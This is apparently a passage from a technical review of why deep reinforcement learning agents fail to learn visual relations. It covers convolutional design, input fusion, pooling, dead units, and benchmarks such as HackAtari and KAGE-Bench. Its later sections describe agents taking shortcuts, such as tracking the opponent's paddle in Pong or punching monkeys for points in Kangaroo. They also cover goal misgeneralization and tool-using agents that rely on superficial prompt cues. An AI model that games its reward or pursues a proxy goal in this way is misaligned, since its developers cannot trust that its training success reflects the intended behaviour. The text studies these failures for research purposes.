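A convolutional unit can compare two objects only if both lie inside its receptive field, the patch of image that its output depends on. The width r of this patch grows from layer to layer:

r_l = r_{l−1} + (k_l − 1) × S

Here k_l is the filter width in layer l, and S is the product of the strides (the steps by which the filters move) in all earlier layers. In the 2013 Atari network, r is 8 pixels after one layer and 8 + 3 × 4 = 20 after two. The third layer of the 2015 version raises r to 20 + 2 × 8 = 36, less than half the width of the 84-pixel frame. The network would need three more such layers to span the frame, so distant comparisons happen in its dense layers.

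Many newer agents use Impala, a deeper encoder with 15 convolutional layers. Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, calculate that its receptive field is 141 pixels wide, more than twice the width of a standard 64-pixel Procgen frame. A small receptive field therefore can't explain why agents with this encoder fail.

A unit whose receptive field covers both objects must still compare them correctly at every possible offset. Kim and colleagues suspected that their networks learned a separate template for each offset. Attention applies the same comparison to every pair of positions, which is why Zambaldi and colleagues built their relational agents on it.

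### Two images joined at the input

Convolution should work well when the things to compare are at the same place in two images. Park and colleagues tested such a case in *Dual Goal Representations*, using a second version of Lights Out from the *OGBench* benchmark (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024). A simulated robot arm has to press buttons until the board matches a goal. The agent receives 64 × 64 colour images of the current scene and the goal. It learns from recordings of a scripted policy that presses buttons at random, so exploration plays no part.

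The researchers compared two ways of feeding two images to the network. In early fusion, they stacked the images into one input with six colour channels and passed it through a single encoder. In late fusion, each image went through its own encoder, and the network then combined the features. With early fusion, the agent succeeded in 22 per cent of trials on a 3 × 3 board and 65 per cent on a 4 × 4 board. With late fusion, it succeeded in no trials on either board.

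The difference probably arises because each button occupies the same pixels in both images. When the images are stacked, a single filter receives a button's current colour and goal colour together, so it can act as one of Kim and colleagues' subtraction templates. Because the offset is always zero, one template works for every button. With separate encoders, the network has to compress each board before it can compare them.

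Late fusion did not hurt performance in the other image tasks. Park and colleagues' learned goal features, which require late fusion, scored 78 against 66 for plain early fusion in a medium-sized maze and 40 against 26 in a large one. In three tasks with cubes and household objects, they scored about the same as early fusion or slightly better. Late fusion seems to hurt performance when the agent has to compare many small items position by position.

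In the main experiments, the early-fusion agents had separate encoders for the policy and value networks, while the late-fusion agents shared their encoders between the two. This difference complicates the comparison between early and late fusion, and the paper doesn't specify whether the direct test of fusion kept it.

### The same puzzle as a state vector

With state vectors as input, the same learning algorithm scored only 5 on the 3 × 3 board and 14 on the 4 × 4 board. Images seem to have raised scores more than fourfold, but the settings differed. The vector agents trained for a million steps on batches of 1,024 examples, and the image agents for half a million on batches of 256. The vector agents processed eight times as many examples, so a lack of training doesn't explain their lower scores, although they may have overfitted the recordings. The image agents also had a convolutional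 encoder and trained partly on randomly altered images. The benchmark's designers had also made the robot arm transparent and adjusted the colours to make the images easy to interpret.

The choice of algorithm matters even more. The table shows success rates, in per cent, from the original *OGBench* experiments.

| Algorithm | 3 × 3, vector | 3 × 3, images | 4 × 4, vector | 4 × 4, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
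| GCIVL | 6 | 21 | 13 | 60 |
| GCIQL | 95 | 1 | 26 | 16 |
| HIQL | 12 | 73 | 7 | 60 |

GCIVL, the algorithm in the fusion test, estimates only the value of states. GCIQL also estimates the value of each action, and HIQL adds a second level that picks intermediate goals. The HIQL score on the 4 × 4 board with images is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 41 points.

On the 3 × 3 board, switching from vectors to images lowers GCIQL's score by 94 points and raises HIQL's by 61, with the same recordings and puzzle. The vector contains what the agent needs, since GCIQL nearly always solves the board with it. Weight sharing may be what helps GCIVL with images, as it may have helped DQN in freeway. But it can't be the whole explanation, because GCIQL's image agents share weights too, and they fail.

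### When the images don't line up

In image-goal navigation, a robot has to find the place where someone took a given photograph. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) also found that early fusion beat late fusion. But rearranging the pixels so that a single convolutional layer could compare local patches of the two images didn't improve performance. The robot usually views the scene from a different position than the photographer did, so matching objects rarely occupy the same pixels. The best agents compared the images patch by patch and needed a pretrained encoder.

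The theoretical case against late fusion is less conclusive than the puzzle results. *DAGR* (2026) starts from the data processing inequality, by which a separately encoded goal φ(g) can't contain more information about the right action than the goal g itself. The same limit applies to a joint encoder, which also receives the current state. But a joint encoder can describe the goal differently for each state, while a separate encoder has to use one description for all of them. The paper notes that this does not prove late fusion must be worse.

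*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) attributes the problem to limited capacity. Its network estimates values for all goals at once, which makes learning efficient, but it uses equal computation for every goal even though the agent pursues only one. The remedy is to train a second network that takes the chosen goal as input from the start. Both arguments apply to networks of limited size. An unlimited network would lose nothing through late fusion if its encoders kept all the information.

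### The layer after the convolutions

An encoder outputs a grid of H × W positions with C features at each. The usual network flattens this grid and connects every value to every unit of the first dense layer, which takes H × W × C × D weights for D units. An Impala encoder at four times its normal width turns a 64-pixel frame into an 8 × 8 grid with 128 features. With 256 dense units, this connection has about 2.1 million weights, none shared between positions.

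Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, blame this connection for the known problem that larger networks often play worse. They trained Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on 20 Atari games for 200 million steps, with five runs per game. Making the whole network four times wider lowered its scores, and widening only the first dense layer to reach the same number of weights lowered them almost as much.

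Two further results support this conclusion. When Sokar and Castro added convolutional layers in front of the widened dense layer, scores rose greatly. Pruning, which removes weights during training, was already known to help large networks, and they found that pruning only the connection after the encoder worked better than pruning the whole network.

Their own remedy is global average pooling, which replaces each feature map F with its average over all positions:

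g_c = (1 / HW) × Σᵢ Σⱼ F_ijc

The connection then needs only C × D weights, or 32,768 in the example above. Pooling outperformed pruning, weight penalties, normalisation and a more complex network that splits the grid into tokens. It also improved scores across all 60 Atari games and on Procgen. *Impoola* (2025) independently proposed a similar change.

### What pooling does to relative position

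Averaging discards the position of each feature. If one feature map responds only to balls and another only to squares, a ball to the left of a square gives almost the same two averages as a ball to its right, and no later layer can recover the difference. With pooling, the encoder has to compute "left of" itself, using units whose receptive fields cover both objects, as Impala's do. Pooling therefore moves the comparison from the dense layer, which learns each position separately, to filters that apply the same weights everywhere. This should suit a relation that holds anywhere in the image, but Sokar and Castro measured game scores and did not test relations directly.

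Flattening can work better than pooling when position on the screen already encodes a relation. Trumpp and colleagues note that the flattened version often starts with an advantage in games such as Jumper and Coinrun, where the camera follows the player. An object's position on the screen then also gives its position relative to the player, so a dense layer can learn to detect an enemy to the player's right from fixed screen positions, which pooling discards.

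### Sharper images

Trumpp and colleagues varied the image resolution in Procgen from 48 to 112 pixels a side and kept the games, levels and rewards the same. They trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each game for 25 million steps and tested them on new levels, scoring random play as 0 and the best possible play as 1.

The flattened network did best at 80 pixels, with an average score of 0.527. The pooled network kept improving up to 112 pixels and reached 0.674. Both scored about 0.9 on the training levels, so they differed mostly in how well they handled new levels. Between 64 and 112 pixels, the flattened connection in the widest network grows from 2.1 million to 6.4 million weights, while the pooled one stays the same size.

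Adding a fourth block of convolutional layers also let the flattened network benefit from sharper images. The block widens the receptive field but shrinks the grid that feeds the dense layer. Trumpp and colleagues suspect that the improvement comes from the smaller grid, and reducing the number of dense units improved performance too.

Sharper images helped most in games with small or distant objects, including Heist, where the agent matches keys to locks. Govindarajan and colleagues had classed Heist as perceptually easy because object masks helped little there, but if their masks had the usual low resolution, they couldn't restore detail lost in the small frame. In Plunder, where the agent has to compare ships with a cue ship, sharper images did not fix the poor learning on the easier levels, so seeing two objects more clearly doesn't ensure that the agent learns to compare them.

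### Learning from one number per step

An encoder trained by reward keeps a distinction only if doing so reduces the training error. Early in training on the small game with two keys, the agent has probably never reached the goal, so every reward in its memory is 0. DQN's target is then γ times the highest Q-estimate at the next observation. A network that outputs 0 for every image and action matches all of these targets exactly. It can give every image the same features without increasing the error, so minimizing the error does not preserve the difference between a red key and a blue one.

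Researchers call this loss of distinctions feature collapse. When the first reward arrives, the network has to separate states that it has learned to treat alike. Conserva and colleagues cite earlier work in which preventing collapse was very important in games with rare rewards. They also cite studies in which resetting agents' networks to random weights helped them learn from less play.

Moving targets make this worse. DQN's targets depend on its own estimates, so they change as it learns, and features that suited the early targets may not suit later ones. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) calls the result plasticity loss, a gradual decline in a network's ability to fit new data, which usually reflects overspecialisation to the early stages of training. The paper argues that most remedies modify the network without explaining why the loss occurs.

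But a weak signal can't be the only cause. The convolutional networks in the same/different experiments received the correct answer with every picture, and many still failed to learn the relation or to apply it to new shapes. The sliding-puzzle agents received feedback at every step and still failed on new photographs.

### Units that stop responding

Most of these networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the sum is negative for every image, the unit is dead. It always outputs 0 and receives no training signal, so it cannot recover through ordinary training. A dormant unit has a very small average output compared with the rest of its layer. Both kinds reduce what the policy can distinguish. If only three units in a layer respond, the layers after it receive three numbers, and the policy cannot distinguish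 screens that produce the same three.

Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, isolates one cause by never training the encoder, which keeps its random starting weights. The inputs to the first dense layer then stay fixed while that layer learns. The quantity that matters is their offset:

offset = ‖mean input‖ / √(sum of the variances of the inputs)

If the offset is small, the inputs for different screens scatter around zero, and a unit with random weights responds to only some screens. If the offset is large, the inputs cluster tightly far from zero, so the unit usually responds to all screens or to none, and a unit that responds to none is dead. The median offset in Pong is 27.5 because most of the screen is a bright background that never changes.

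Subtracting the average screen from every frame reduces the offset without changing the game. In Pong, this raised the number of live units from 3–6 to 59–63 out of 64. With the subtraction, every agent with a frozen encoder reached a training score of 18 (the maximum is 21) within 5 million steps, about as fast as agents with a trained encoder on ordinary screens. Without it, none reached that score within 50 million steps.

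In Breakout, the same change kept more units alive but did not clearly raise scores. Agents with frozen encoders stayed at least 200 points behind those with trained ones. Norton also kept more Breakout units alive by dividing the layer's learning rate by 49. Those agents scored lower, though the smaller rate may have slowed learning. In earlier and much longer runs, Pong agents reached expert play with only 3 to 8 live units. Pong may not need many because it depends mainly on where the ball is relative to the paddle.

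The number of live units is a poor measure of what an agent has learned. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reported that this number tracks the complexity of the game, but Norton found both very low and very high counts in Pong with the same encoders.

Feature rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the features vary, can also be misleading. In *PRIME* (2026), a study of simulated drones without image inputs, the baseline method kept the highest rank, but 40 to 45 per cent of its units were dormant and its policy was no better.

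Findings also differ on where inactive units occur. Sokar and Castro found them mainly in the dense layers. Trumpp and colleagues found similar proportions in the dense layers of their pooled and flattened networks, and an especially high share in the first convolutional block. The two studies used different algorithms and games, so either pattern may be specific to its setting.

### Features and data that limit each other

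An agent that can't distinguish two states acts the same way in both, so it seldom collects the experience that would teach it the difference. Suppose a task requires n choices between two keys by colour, and any wrong choice makes the goal unreachable. An agent that can't match colours succeeds by luck with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is about 3 per cent for five choices and 0.1 per cent for ten. It therefore rarely gets the reward it needs to learn to match colours.

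Solbach and Tsotsos's curriculum results fit this account, but either half of the loop can also cause failure on its own. Q-learning failed on Du and colleagues' combination lock even though it knew the exact state, so good features don't ensure good exploration. The Lights Out agents learned from fixed recordings, so poor data collection can't explain why GCIQL dropped from 95 to 1 when images replaced vectors.

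A direct test would train a pixel agent on play recorded by a state-vector agent, and a state-vector agent on play recorded by a pixel agent. If the pixel agent learned the task from the state-vector agent's recordings, its own data had been the problem. None of the experiments described here swaps the data, so it is unknown how much the feedback loop between an agent's behavior and its training data affects learning.

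### What DQN and PPO treat as alike

An agent can also master its task without representing the relation, because its training objective doesn't require it. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compares the features of DQN and PPO agents that solved the same maze from top-down images. The maze has six forks on the way to the goal. The agents' networks differed only in their output layers.

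The researchers measured how similar the network's features were for every pair of positions, then looked at two kinds of pairs. Some positions are equivalent under an MDP homomorphism, meaning that they pose the same problem once the actions are renamed. Others merely share the same best action. DQN gave similar features to the equivalent positions, and PPO gave similar features to those with the same best action.

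The two groupings overlap little. Of all pairs, 2.4 per cent are equivalent and 30 per cent share a best action, but only 5 per cent of those that share a best action are equivalent. PPO's pattern therefore can't be a by-product of the other grouping.

DQN and PPO also differ in how they collect data. Halvagal and colleagues controlled for this with Deep SARSA, which estimates values like DQN but learns from its current play like PPO. On a smaller maze, its features followed DQN's pattern, so the objective seems to matter more than how the data is collected.

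It is less clear that DQN learned the symmetry itself. Halvagal and colleagues acknowledge that equivalent positions in this maze also have equal values, so a network that grouped positions only by value would produce the same result. In Pong, where they could test only for top-to-bottom mirror images, the similarity between DQN's representations of mirrored screens was only slightly above the baseline. They suggest that the local filters of convolutional networks may make such global symmetries hard to represent.

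In the game with two keys, PPO only has to represent which key fits when that changes the next move. It can use the same features to step forward towards the right key and towards the open door, although the colours matter only in the first case. DQN only has to represent which key fits to the extent that this changes the expected return.

Halvagal and colleagues also trained agents on one Atari game for 10 million steps and then moved them to another. DQN improved in five of six pairings, but four of the gains were smaller than the standard deviation of the scores without earlier training. Training first on Space Invaders halved DQN's score on Pong, perhaps because the axis of symmetry changes from vertical to horizontal. PPO got worse in five of the six pairings. Halvagal and colleagues describe the link between the features and better transfer as a correlation. To test whether the features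 cause the better transfer, they propose adding a loss that makes PPO learn the symmetry.

### Which causes have the best evidence

1. The connection between the convolutional and dense layers has the strongest support. Widening it alone reproduces the loss of performance, and shrinking it helps with two algorithms and two sets of games. However, this evidence concerns game scores, and none of the experiments tests whether pooling helps an agent learn an abstract relation.
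2. The place where the network compares two things comes next. Early fusion made the difference between 0 and 65 per cent in a task that depends on comparison, with fixed data. That result comes from two puzzles and one algorithm. The limited reach of filters explains less, at least in deep encoders.
3. The training objective clearly affects which states get similar features, and the Deep SARSA control is a good one. The evidence that these features change what an agent can do afterwards is weak.
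4. Collapsed features and inactive units occur often and can slow learning severely, as in Pong. But keeping units alive did not clearly help in Breakout, and networks trained with full labels fail on the same relation.
5. The loop between features and exploration is plausible and fits many failures, but it has the weakest evidence because no experiment here separates it from the other causes.

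## High scores without the relation

An agent takes a shortcut when it acts on a cue that predicts the right action in training but isn't the relation that makes the action right. Suppose one policy follows the relation, another follows the cue, and both choose the same action in every state they encounter in training. They earn the same reward, so their training scores are identical. Training also doesn't push the network to drop the cue, because acting on it never lowers the reward. Testing on more episodes of the same game doesn't reveal the difference either. Detecting the shortcut requires examining the policy itself or putting the agent in a situation where the cue and the relation point to different actions.

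### Pong and the wrong paddle

In Pong, the agent moves a paddle up and down to return a ball to an opponent. The relation that matters is whether the ball is above or below the agent's paddle. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that an agent can instead return the ball by keeping its paddle level with the opponent's, without using the ball's position. This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a small delay, so the heights of the paddle and the ball correlate at above 99 per cent.

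They noticed this because they could read the policies of their agents, SCoBots, which compute named relations from an object list and choose actions with a decision tree. In Pong, the tree based its decision on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable signal because the ball flickers on the screen. Even with an object list, the agent had learned a relation ("level with") between the wrong pair of objects.

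To check, they made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Scores fell to the level of random play, both for the SCoBots and for pixel agents trained with PPO or DQN. The pixel agents' importance maps, which highlight the parts of the image that influence a decision, had marked the ball and both paddles, so anyone who looked at them would have concluded that the agents played for sensible reasons. But the maps don't show how the network compares those objects.

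A screen with one paddle missing is also unfamiliar to a pixel agent, and that alone could make it fail. A second version avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but freezing its paddle after it returns the ball. In both versions, the ball and the agent's paddle behave as before.

The remedy for the SCoBots was to delete the opponent from their object list before training. These agents could play both ordinary Pong and the version with the invisible opponent. Once they could play the ordinary game, success in the other was almost guaranteed, since hiding the opponent doesn't change their input. Their success in the ordinary game is more informative, because it means that Pong is playable without the shortcut.

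### Making Atari games easier

Several of the same researchers then tested whether Pong was an exception. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) introduced HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on 33 Atari games. The games' source code isn't public, so the variations work by editing the console's memory while a game runs. For the frozen paddle, the program reads the ball's horizontal speed from memory. Whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, the program overwrites the opponent's vertical position with its previous value.

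Most of the variations make a game easier, or at least no harder. Earlier work had found that DQN agents fail on more complicated versions of their training games, but people may also do worse on those versions, so the added difficulty could explain the drop. If an agent does worse on an easier version, difficulty can't be the reason.

The tests covered 17 games and 32 variations (the paper gives 30 in one place), with 30 episodes per setting and no further training. The pixel agents were DQN, three agents derived from it (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), PPO, and IMPALA, which collects experience from many copies of a game at once. All had trained on the original games for 200 million frames.

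Blüml and colleagues use two measures. The human-normalised score is (A − R) / |H − R|, where A is the agent's score, R the score of random play and H that of a professional game tester. They average it over the variations of each game, then summarise the games and runs with the interquartile mean. The second measure is the change in performance:

change = [(M_new − R_new) − (M_old − R_old)] / |M_old − R_old|

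Here M is the player's score and R is the score from random play, both measured in the new and old versions of the game. A change of −100 per cent means that the agent's score has fallen to that of random play. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, and random play gets about −20.6. DQN dropped from 19 to −15, a change of −86 per cent.

Every pixel agent did significantly worse over the whole set. IMPALA still averaged above the human reference on the variations, but it lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games in the human comparison, and the other agents lost more. The table shows raw scores before and after some of the changes.

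| Game and change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars stand still | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite, ice floes aligned and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Pong, opponent's paddle freezes | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 8 → 10 | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders, shields 3 pixels to the right | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
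| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

Freeway is perhaps the clearest case. When the cars stop moving, the agent only has to walk around them, yet DQN no longer crossed at all. The failures are also inconsistent. In a second version of Freeway with stopped cars, PPO scored 39, better than in the original game, while IMPALA fell to 11.

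Blüml and colleagues conclude that changing the architecture helps more than changing the algorithm, since IMPALA has a more complex network. But they report in the main text that PPO used the standard Atari network, and in the appendix that it used an IMPALA-style encoder. If the appendix is right, PPO's large drops are evidence against the architectural explanation.

### What the human study can support

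To confirm that the variations are easier, Blüml and colleagues recruited people online to play 15 of the games and one variation of each. They kept 128 of the 160 people who completed the study (the main text also mentions 134), so each game had about eight or nine players. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and its variation for another 15. Players earned a bonus for high scores.

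People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, drastically in 11. They fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man and slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that chase the player. Every pixel agent scored zero in that variation.

The study supports the claim that the variations are manageable, but the comparison favours people in two ways. The variation always came last, so the players had already practised for about half an hour, and they could keep learning while they played it, whereas the agents' weights were fixed. The measure of change also makes improvements look larger for players who start with low scores. People improved by 55 per cent in Pong, but only from −15 to −12, which is still a heavy defeat and below IMPALA's 6. The averages are also uncertain because each game had so few players. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the easier Frostbite runs from 1,369 to 15,306.

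A drop in score isn't always evidence of a shortcut. In Kangaroo, the player is meant to climb to a captive joey, but Delfosse and colleagues point out that punching monkeys earns more points, so agents stay at the bottom and punch. Removing the monkeys takes away the agents' source of points, and their scores fall to zero. This shows that the game's reward favours something other than rescuing the joey, and it's hard to say the agents were taking the right actions for the wrong reasons. The same may apply to the Seaquest variation without enemies, where DQN's score fell from 5,916 to 268.

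In other games, an agent may fail because it has never been in such a state, not because it relied on a particular cue. Blüml and colleagues write that agents "consistently rely on shortcut learning", but the scores alone can't establish this. Pong is the best-supported case because researchers inspected a policy and found the cue it used.

### Agents that receive objects drop too

The SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, 20 per cent, and lost less than 30 per cent on 9 of the 15 games. Blüml and colleagues also tested agents whose input is a masked image, which either blanks out everything except the objects or shows each object's position with a plain mark. These agents trained for 40 million frames instead of 200 million. The next table compares both kinds with the pixel version of PPO.

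| Game and change | Pixels | Objects on a blank background | Object positions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player red | 99 → −1 | 94 → 80 | 96 → 96 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 391 → 4 | 216 → 99 | 259 → 256 |
| Pong, opponent's paddle freezes | 18 → −15 | 18 → 12 | 19 → 12 |
| Freeway, all cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 |
| Frostbite, ice floes aligned and still | 301 → 9 | 278 → 11 | 290 → 4 |

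As expected, colour changes hardly affect agents whose input contains no colour. In Pong, agents with masked inputs kept winning when the opponent's paddle froze, even though their inputs still included it. Perhaps the ball is easier to find in a masked image, so agents would be less likely to learn the shortcut. But in Freeway and Frostbite, agents that received the objects failed as completely as the pixel agents.

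Blüml and colleagues conclude that an object-based description helps but is not enough. It removes differences in appearance, but the network still has to learn which comparisons matter, and training on the original games doesn't require it to learn the right ones. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which replaces the objects' absolute coordinates with relative ones, also uses HackAtari as a zero-shot test.

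### Playing without the picture

Some agents can solve a game without seeing the screen. In *Human-level but not human-like*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues tested a leading deep reinforcement learning algorithm on a static game, with either the picture or only the agent's own location as input. It solved the game faster with only the location. That makes sense if nothing else in the game changes, because the location then determines the state. The agent can learn the best move for each location without knowing what a ladder or an enemy is.

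Dubey and colleagues attribute the result to the algorithm's lack of prior knowledge. In their experiment, people solved a game that showed only their own position much faster than one that showed a scene but prevented them from using their usual visual knowledge.

The human results for HackAtari should be read with the same caution as those for the same/different puzzles, because the participants already knew what cars, fish and balls are. The difference between people and agents doesn't establish that the algorithms are unable to learn relations, since it may come largely from that knowledge.

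### Encoders that keep too much or too little

Song and colleagues studied observational overfitting, in which an agent relies on irrelevant features. Hüyük and colleagues use recognition regret and decision regret to distinguish two forms of it. An over-specific encoder keeps irrelevant details along with the relevant ones, and the decision layers then respond differently to the same situation when the irrelevant details change. An under-specific encoder keeps only a cue that worked in training, and no decision layers can recover the missing information.

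An agent's loss of reward in a new environment can be split into a decision part and a recognition part. The agent is trained in one environment and tested in another that differs only in its observations. The reward gained by keeping the encoder and retraining the decision layers in the test environment is the decision part of the loss. The further gain from retraining the encoder as well is the recognition part. Rewards are scaled so that the total loss is at most 1.

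The first example is a small maze with a key and a locked door of the same colour. In training, the door is red in the north, green in the centre and blue in the south, so an agent could work out the route from the colour without looking for the door. In the test, the key and door are always grey. Three agents with the same network saw the maze through different filters, and all reached a training loss of 0.07 or less.

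The agent with the unaltered input lost 0.91 in the test, 0.65 of it in the decision layers. Its encoder had kept colour as well as the door's position, so a grey maze looked like a new one. A second filter added false doors, so only colour distinguished the mazes. That agent lost 0.84, 0.61 of it in the encoder. The third filter painted every key and door grey, and its agent lost nothing. These splits varied a lot between runs. The difference between the agents was barely visible in their training scores.

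The maze inputs were MiniGrid's symbolic arrays, so this kind of overfitting isn't limited to pixels. An irrelevant colour code in an array can mislead a network much as an irrelevant patch of colour in an image can.

The second example is a version of Pong that plays out identically each time and ends after one point. Hüyük and colleagues added a progress bar that counts frames, and decorative images whose style changes between training and test. An agent that saw only the progress bar learned to time its moves by the frame count. It lost 0.02 in training and 0.95 when the game started from a new position, mostly because its encoder contained nothing about the ball. An agent that saw the game and the decorations but not the bar still worked from new starting positions. It lost 0.64 when the decorations changed, and nearly all of that loss came from the decision layers.

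The two failures need different remedies, and fixing one can cause the other. In the maze, Hüyük and colleagues shrank the encoder's output to stop it from keeping irrelevant details. The decision part of the loss fell, but the encoder then relied on the colour of the key and door, and the total loss did not improve.

### When only the rendering changes

HackAtari changes colours in some games and the behaviour of objects in others. An agent may fail because it no longer recognises what it sees, or because it recognises everything but applies the wrong rule. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) isolates the first kind of failure, using a side-scrolling platformer in which the agent runs right and jumps. The background, lighting or characters change while the layout, physics and rewards stay the same.

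They also prove that a change of rendering can affect such an agent only through its choice of actions. Let s be the hidden state, ξ the visual settings and O_ξ(o | s) the probability that these settings turn s into image o. A pixel policy π(a | o) chooses actions from images. Averaging over the images gives the induced state policy:

π_ξ(a | s) = Σ_o π(a | o) · O_ξ(o | s)

Suppose the pixel policy jumps at the edge of a cliff with probability 0.95 when the background is black and 0.10 when it is purple. If the background is always black, the induced policy jumps at that edge 95 per cent of the time. If the game shows each colour in half the episodes, it jumps there 52.5 per cent of the time.

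By the theorem, the pixel policy under settings ξ earns exactly the same return as π_ξ acting directly on the state. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, so an image can affect the future only by changing the agent's action. Any difference in return between two visual settings is therefore a difference between two state policies in the same game. The result holds for agents that act on the current image alone, so the PPO agents in this study received single frames.

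These agents trained for 25 million steps, with ten runs for each of 34 pairs of training and test settings. The table shows the share of episodes in which the agent got almost to the end of the course.

| What changes | Success in training setting | Success in test setting | Relative drop, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters, such as brightness or hue | 0.83 | 0.11 | 86.8 |
| Lighting effects | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80.5 |
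| Colour of the layout | 0.86 | 0.32 | 62.8 |
| Background | 0.90 | 0.42 | 53.3 |
| Distracting objects | 0.81 | 0.56 | 30.9 |
| The agent's appearance | 0.76 | 0.60 | 21.1 |

With filters, the agents covered only 12 per cent less distance but rarely finished, so average distance would have missed most of the drop in performance. Success rate is also a flawed measure, because a policy that ignores the screen and always runs right and jumps succeeds 59 per cent of the time. That policy still earns a terrible return, since jumping reduces its reward. Under filters and lighting effects, the trained agents finished less often than it did.

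The ranking of the changes depends on the benchmark's design. Cherepanov and colleagues picked the 34 pairs after a trial run, partly to include severe failures. They also recorded each run's best result at any point in training, which probably makes the gaps look smaller than they would at a fixed stopping point.

Changing the colours of random patches in the training images, a form of the RAD method, improved results on seven of the eight hardest pairs, but large gaps remained. CURL and two other methods did not learn the game at all. Although cropping had helped the simulated robots, Cherepanov and colleagues attribute these failures to shifting and cropping, which change the screen positions an agent needs to judge its distance from a cliff.

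KAGE-Bench therefore measures failures caused by changes in appearance. The failure with the frozen paddle in Pong is closer to a relational one, since every object looks the same as before but the paddle no longer moves with the ball. The results for masked-input agents fit this distinction, because those agents were much less sensitive to colour than pixel agents but still failed in Freeway and Frostbite.

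### Whether varied training removes shortcuts

One can object that these tests are unfair. An agent trained only on ordinary Pong has no reason to rely on the ball rather than the paddle, because both earn the same reward. On this view, the agent has solved the problem it was given, and its failure on a changed game reflects its training data. If so, agents trained on varied levels should learn the relation.

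This largely holds for appearance. In KAGE-Bench, agents trained on a black background lost 98.9 per cent of their success on purple, lime and indigo backgrounds. Agents trained on red, green and blue backgrounds lost only 18.8 per cent on the same three colours. Agents trained with three photographs as backgrounds did as well on a new photograph as on the old ones.

An agent can ignore a background, but in the sliding puzzle it has to compare parts of the photograph with each other. Training on 100 photographs left success on new ones close to zero. Varying irrelevant details teaches an agent to ignore them, but doesn't necessarily teach it a relation between the things that remain.

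Variation also has to include enough cases in which the shortcut fails. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analyze this for a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so going to the corner almost always works as well as going to the cheese. Let α be the share of training levels where the two differ, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. The corner policy loses at most 1 on each of those levels, so its average loss is at most α. If training can stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best, it may stop at the corner policy when α ≤ ε. That policy does badly in a test where the cheese is usually elsewhere.

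The theorem shows only that ordinary training can end this way, but in the accompanying experiments, agents trained on randomly generated levels did learn the wrong goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing the training levels by regret, the difference between the agent's return on a level and the best possible return. An adversary keeps selecting the levels with the highest regret. While the mouse ignores the cheese, regret is highest on levels with the cheese away from the corner, so the mouse trains on these often until it learns to go to the cheese. They prove that a policy within ε of the best possible worst-case regret loses at most ε on any mix of the available levels. In their experiments, existing algorithms for selecting high-regret levels were more robust than training on random levels, but still sometimes learned the wrong goal.

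The guarantee assumes that the adversary can create levels where the cue fails and that the reward in those levels is correct. Ordinary Pong has no such levels, so someone would have to add the frozen paddle before the adversary could choose it. HackAtari can do this with almost no extra computation, but Blüml and colleagues trained their agents only on the original games.

How often a cue has to fail before an agent stops relying on it probably depends on the task. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studies agents that learn through reinforcement learning when to use a tool. These agents can rely on superficial cues in the prompt instead of judging whether the task needs the tool. The shortcut largely disappeared once the correlation between cue and task fell below about 80 per cent. An additional reward for using the tool only when necessary also removed it without lowering performance, although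 the study used controlled, synthetic data. In Pong the correlation is above 99 per cent. The two figures measure different things, but the correlation in Pong is clearly high enough that a shortcut carries very little risk for the agent.

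## Giving the agent objects and symbols

An agent that receives objects still has to work out which relations between them matter. This may be why such agents failed in the altered versions of Freeway and Frostbite. Some designers supplied only the objects, while others also built the important relation into the input.

### The 2016 case for symbols

*Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning* (Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan, 2016) lists four weaknesses of deep reinforcement learning. The method needs very large amounts of data, a trained network often does badly on a slightly different task, the agents react without planning or reasoning about causes, and people can't easily follow why an agent chose an action. To address all four, the paper proposes a system in which a neural network turns the image into symbols and a separate part of the program learns from those symbols which actions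 to take.

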